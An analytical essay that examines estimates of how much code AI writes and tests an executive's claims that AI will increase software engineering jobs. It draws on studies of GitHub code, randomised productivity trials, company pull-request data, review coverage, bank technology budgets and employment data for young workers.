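Researchers without access to company records can study public code instead. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (blocks of code that each do one job) in Python, a widely used programming language. Their human-written examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To get AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did the same job and differed mainly in whether a human or an AI wrote them.

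The program scored 0.964 on a standard test using examples it had not seen, which means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. The researchers then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

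Codeium's 45% from the same year is higher, but the two figures don't conflict. The GitHub estimate includes developers who used no AI, whereas everyone in Codeium's count had installed an AI tool. Daniotti and colleagues also counted functions, so a three-line function counted the same as a 300-line one, while Codeium's later measure counted bytes. Daniotti and colleagues called their result remarkably similar to what Google and Microsoft had claimed for their own code. That is mildly reassuring, though the units differ so much that the similarity may be partly luck.

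The main limitation is that the data end a month after Windsurf released its agent, so they describe the period of autocomplete and chat. They also cover only public projects in one language, and companies may use AI differently on private code.

Some newer counts rely on work being explicitly credited to AI. In early 2026, Claude Code authored 4% of all public commits on GitHub, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. This figure covers only one tool and counts every commit equally, whatever its size. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) searched for comments in which developers credited AI, with phrases such as "generated by", and found 35,278 with code attached, across 12,944 projects. Such a search can show how people use AI, but not what share of code AI wrote, because most developers have no reason to leave a comment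 crediting it.

Surveys cover private code too, but they rely on people's guesses. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers about their work in 2025. On average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Assisted" is broad enough to cover code that Windsurf credited to the developer. Mohan's "well over 90%" was a forecast about software in general, and EconoTimes concluded that the share for the industry as a whole remains unmeasured.

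## Did he expect fewer engineers, and what happened to output and hiring?

Mohan did not expect AI to reduce the number of software engineers, even if it wrote nearly all the code. He argued that writing code takes up only part of an engineer's day, so automating it saves less time than people think. He also thought that companies with a lot left to build would respond to cheaper software by building more of it.

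### Cutting 30 hours to three

On Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky asked how AI companies could predict that AI would write 90% of code while they were "hiring engineers like crazy". Mohan answered with Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. Suppose engineers spend 30 hours of a 100-hour project writing code. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, those 30 hours become three and the project takes 73. The engineers still have to design, review, test, debug and deploy the code.

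Mohan called this "only a 27% improvement", which is correct as a measure of time saved. Output per hour rises by 37%, because 100 hours are now enough for 1.37 projects. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, 70 hours of other work would remain, so output could rise by at most 43%. If writing code takes only 20% of the time, the low end of the range Mohan gave two months later, output could rise by at most 25%.

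| Hours spent writing code, out of 100 | How fast AI makes the writing | Total hours | Time saved | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 times faster | 73 | 27% | 37% |
| 30 | Instant | 70 | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 10 times faster | 82 | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | Instant | 80 | 20% | 25% |

This example is hard to reconcile with the productivity gain Mohan claimed for his own company, "over 30, maybe close to 40%". If he meant output, a 40% gain would require AI to make writing code about 21 times faster when it takes 30 hours, and would be impossible when it takes 20. If he meant time, AI would have to save more than 30 hours, which is longer than the writing takes in either case. Either the figure was too high or AI was already helping with other work. The second is plausible, since Mohan told The Pragmatic Engineer that his engineers had become more willing to change parts of the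 code base they didn't know.

Cognition's rule of thumb, that productivity rises by about half of PCW, is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 change in how Windsurf counted PCW. Most customers scored between 30% and 50% before the change and could expect at least 85% after it. By this rule, a customer whose PCW went from 40% to 94% overnight would have gone from a 20% productivity gain to a 47% gain without working any faster, so the rule can fit at most one of the two ways of counting. It was already a rough guide, because Cognition had "generally heard" the ratio from customers, who each measured productivity in their own way.

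### Much more code, somewhat more software

Between February and June 2025, while Mohan was making these claims, METR ran a randomised trial that found the opposite. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026).

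METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Others worked on one task while an agent ran on another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

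Company records avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the shared code after colleagues review them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

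The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers believe these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

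By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. This is good evidence for Mohan's point that AI could write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as productive. The company may also have been unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it didn't limit its use and had a lot of recent code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

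*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even wider gap between code and finished software. It combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of AI use, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, which may well be true of the coding.

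Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that a large supply of code makes up only slightly for a shortage of reviewers. At zero, it would not make up for the shortage at all, as in Mohan's example, where faster typing never shortens a review.

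### Agents that also test and review

Mohan's example assumes that the other 70 hours stay fixed, but his own company, Windsurf, was trying to reduce them. VentureBeat reported that the company had put a web browser inside its IDE so that agents could test their changes and read error logs. If agents also halved those 70 hours, the 100-hour project would take 38 hours, and output would be 2.6 times as high. His 43% limit therefore suits autocomplete better than agents. Demirer and colleagues' data similarly fit a model in which autocomplete affects only the writing of code, while agents also affect later stages.

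At the company with the doubling target, much of the change was in code review. Pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

This saves time, partly because more changes go through without a person checking them. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would not reveal unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Some maintainers may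 have read the code without leaving a comment. People may also take longer to review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Why cheaper software might mean more engineers

Mohan gave his fullest statement on jobs near the end of his interview with The Pragmatic Engineer. He said that predictions of far fewer engineers seemed to come from "people that hate software engineers". He argued that AI raises the return on employing an engineer because each one can do more for the business, and that a company that wants a better product should build more.

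The host described a hypothetical engineer at an ordinary business-software company whose employer believes AI has made the staff 20% or 25% more efficient and plans to cut a quarter of them. Mohan called such employers "really, really short-sighted". He argued that a company that cuts its engineers will improve its product more slowly than a rival that keeps them, and that customers increasingly expect good software. The employer's arithmetic is also wrong, because a team that produces 25% more per person can do the same work with only 20% fewer people.

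Whether firms hire more depends on how much more software they want. In Mohan's example each engineer produces 37% more, so a company that wants the same amount of software needs 73 engineers where it used to need 100. If it wants 37% more software, it keeps all 100, and it hires only if it wants more than that. Mohan said on Lenny's Podcast that some companies are happy with the amount of technology they are building and have a ceiling on what they want. He expected growth at companies with a very high ceiling, but said only that they might have more engineers "in the short term".

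His prediction about total jobs depends on how many companies are of each kind, which he did not estimate. The limited evidence available on demand is discouraging. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Their data did not cover business software, which many engineers work on.

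### JPMorgan Chase

Mohan's main example of a company with plenty left to build was JPMorgan Chase, a Windsurf customer. He said the bank's chief information officer had a software budget of $17 billion a year and more than 50,000 engineers. He argued that once each engineer could produce more, the bank would lose more by not investing, so it should invest "even more".

Gerut (2024) reported in *Top-ranked analyst declares JPMorgan ‘the Nvidia of banking’* that the $17 billion was the bank's total technology investment for 2024. Spending reached $18 billion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*, and JPMorgan Chase's *Investor Reports* put the 2026 budget at about $19.8 billion. That is a 16% rise in two years, in the direction Mohan predicted.

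But the bank expected its total expenses to rise too, from $96 billion in 2025 to $105 billion in 2026, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. Technology's share therefore stays at about 19%. It would probably have grown if the bank had decided that software now offered a much better return. A technology budget also pays for computers, licences and AI services, so it can rise without any new engineers.

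JPMorgan reports more than 320,000 employees, but that total does not show how many are engineers. *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said the bank will hire more AI specialists and fewer bankers. A month later he said the bank retrains and redeploys workers rather than cutting headcount, according to *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026). If Dimon follows through, engineers may do better than bankers at JPMorgan.

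### More senior jobs, fewer first jobs

US job postings have moved in the direction Mohan expected since he spoke. Between late February 2025 and mid-2026, postings for software developers rose by almost 15% while postings overall fell by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level because they had fallen so far before the rise. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026.

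Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring because companies sometimes advertise openings they have little intention of filling. Evidence on how many engineers are employed is more limited. *Software Engineering Job Postings Are Up 18% Since May 2025*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, cites the Federal Reserve as showing US software engineering employment at its highest since November 2023. That would fit Mohan's forecast, but the figure is second-hand and doesn't show who has the jobs.

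The best evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records from ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, and grown by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

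Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no economy-wide job losses. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people, without dismissing more of them. Mohan treats engineers as one group, so his argument could be right about the total number of engineers and still be poor guidance for a new graduate.

Two other explanations for the decline are interest rates and over-hiring. Technology companies hired heavily when borrowing was cheap during the pandemic, and Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT came out. Some of the fall in software jobs was surely a correction. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves attributed the steep fall in young developers' employment to several causes. When they controlled for company-wide changes, the gap linked to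 AI became significant only in 2024.

Neither explanation fully accounts for what has happened since then. The note found that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall took them below it. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations, but it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. They describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it.

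AI helps beginners too, so it isn't obvious why they should fare worse. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found that access to autocomplete raised completed tasks by 26% in three company experiments with 4,867 developers, and that less experienced developers gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what a graduate has, while making experience more valuable. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, gave another reason in Platformer's *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore*. She said a junior employee takes up the time of someone who could be directing many agents, which she called "completely unsustainable for a startup". Most of the technology executives Platformer had interviewed agreed with Mohan that AI would increase demand for engineers, and Kuyda was the first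 to reject the idea outright.

### Building small tools instead of buying them

Mohan also expected companies to make some of the software they used to buy. Windsurf had told all its staff, including salespeople, to build an app with its product, and he said this had saved over half a million dollars on software the company was going to buy. One app was a price-quoting tool that used a customer's size, industry and type of deal to work out what discount to offer. Mohan said commercial versions can cost six figures, but his engineers had never had a good reason to spend their time building one.

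He thought sellers of specialised products for sales, legal or finance teams would suffer most. They sell a long list of features to many companies, each of which wants perhaps 10% of the list. A month later he narrowed the forecast to simple tools that keep few records, and said it was "hubris" to think companies would replace Workday or Salesforce with home-made tools. Those systems hold a business's essential records, and Workday also has to comply with employment rules. The narrower forecast is more convincing, especially since Windsurf still had an engineer check each home-made tool for security before staff used it.

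This could increase or reduce the number of engineering jobs. The makers of niche products might need fewer engineers, and customers who build their own tools may hire none. But Mohan also expected a lot of software that nobody would previously have paid for, and somebody will have to maintain it. The Pragmatic Engineer's host suggested that this maintenance could become a new specialism within a few years. App-store data can't show which effect is larger, because these tools aren't released outside the company that made them.

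### How many engineers is enough?

Mohan hired much more sparingly at Windsurf than his advice to JPMorgan might suggest. He wanted the company to be a "dehydrated entity", with each new employee "a little bit of water", and hired only when a team was overwhelmed. He said surplus employees invent unimportant projects and then persuade colleagues that the projects matter. In April 2025 Windsurf had about 160 employees, just over 50 of them engineers. But he also said that a company trying to cut development time by 99% would probably need more than 200 engineers in the long run.

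These positions are compatible because the hiring rule concerns when to add someone, while 200 is the number of people the company would eventually need. But the rule complicates his forecast. If AI makes an overwhelmed team 37% more productive, the team may no longer be overwhelmed, and by Mohan's rule it should stop hiring until it takes on more work. A company that followed his example would hire fewer people at first and would make up for it only if its ambitions grew quickly.

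By April 2026, at Google, he was stressing a limit on team size. "There is a maximum size of the team," he said, as quoted by Kleiner Perkins, and "the productivity gains of AI need to outpace headcount." If he meant a single working group, a company could still grow by adding more groups of the same size. That would be an old view of his, since Windsurf used squads of three or four engineers and he had told VentureBeat's conference that "more people allow you to grow faster" when they work in small teams.

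If he meant a whole company, the remark is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2025. The second sentence still leaves room for hiring, since a company whose engineers become 37% more productive could employ 10% more of them and produce about 50% more. But a maximum size would eventually stop that growth even if the company wanted to build more, and in 2025 the only limit Mohan had mentioned was a company's own lack of ambition.
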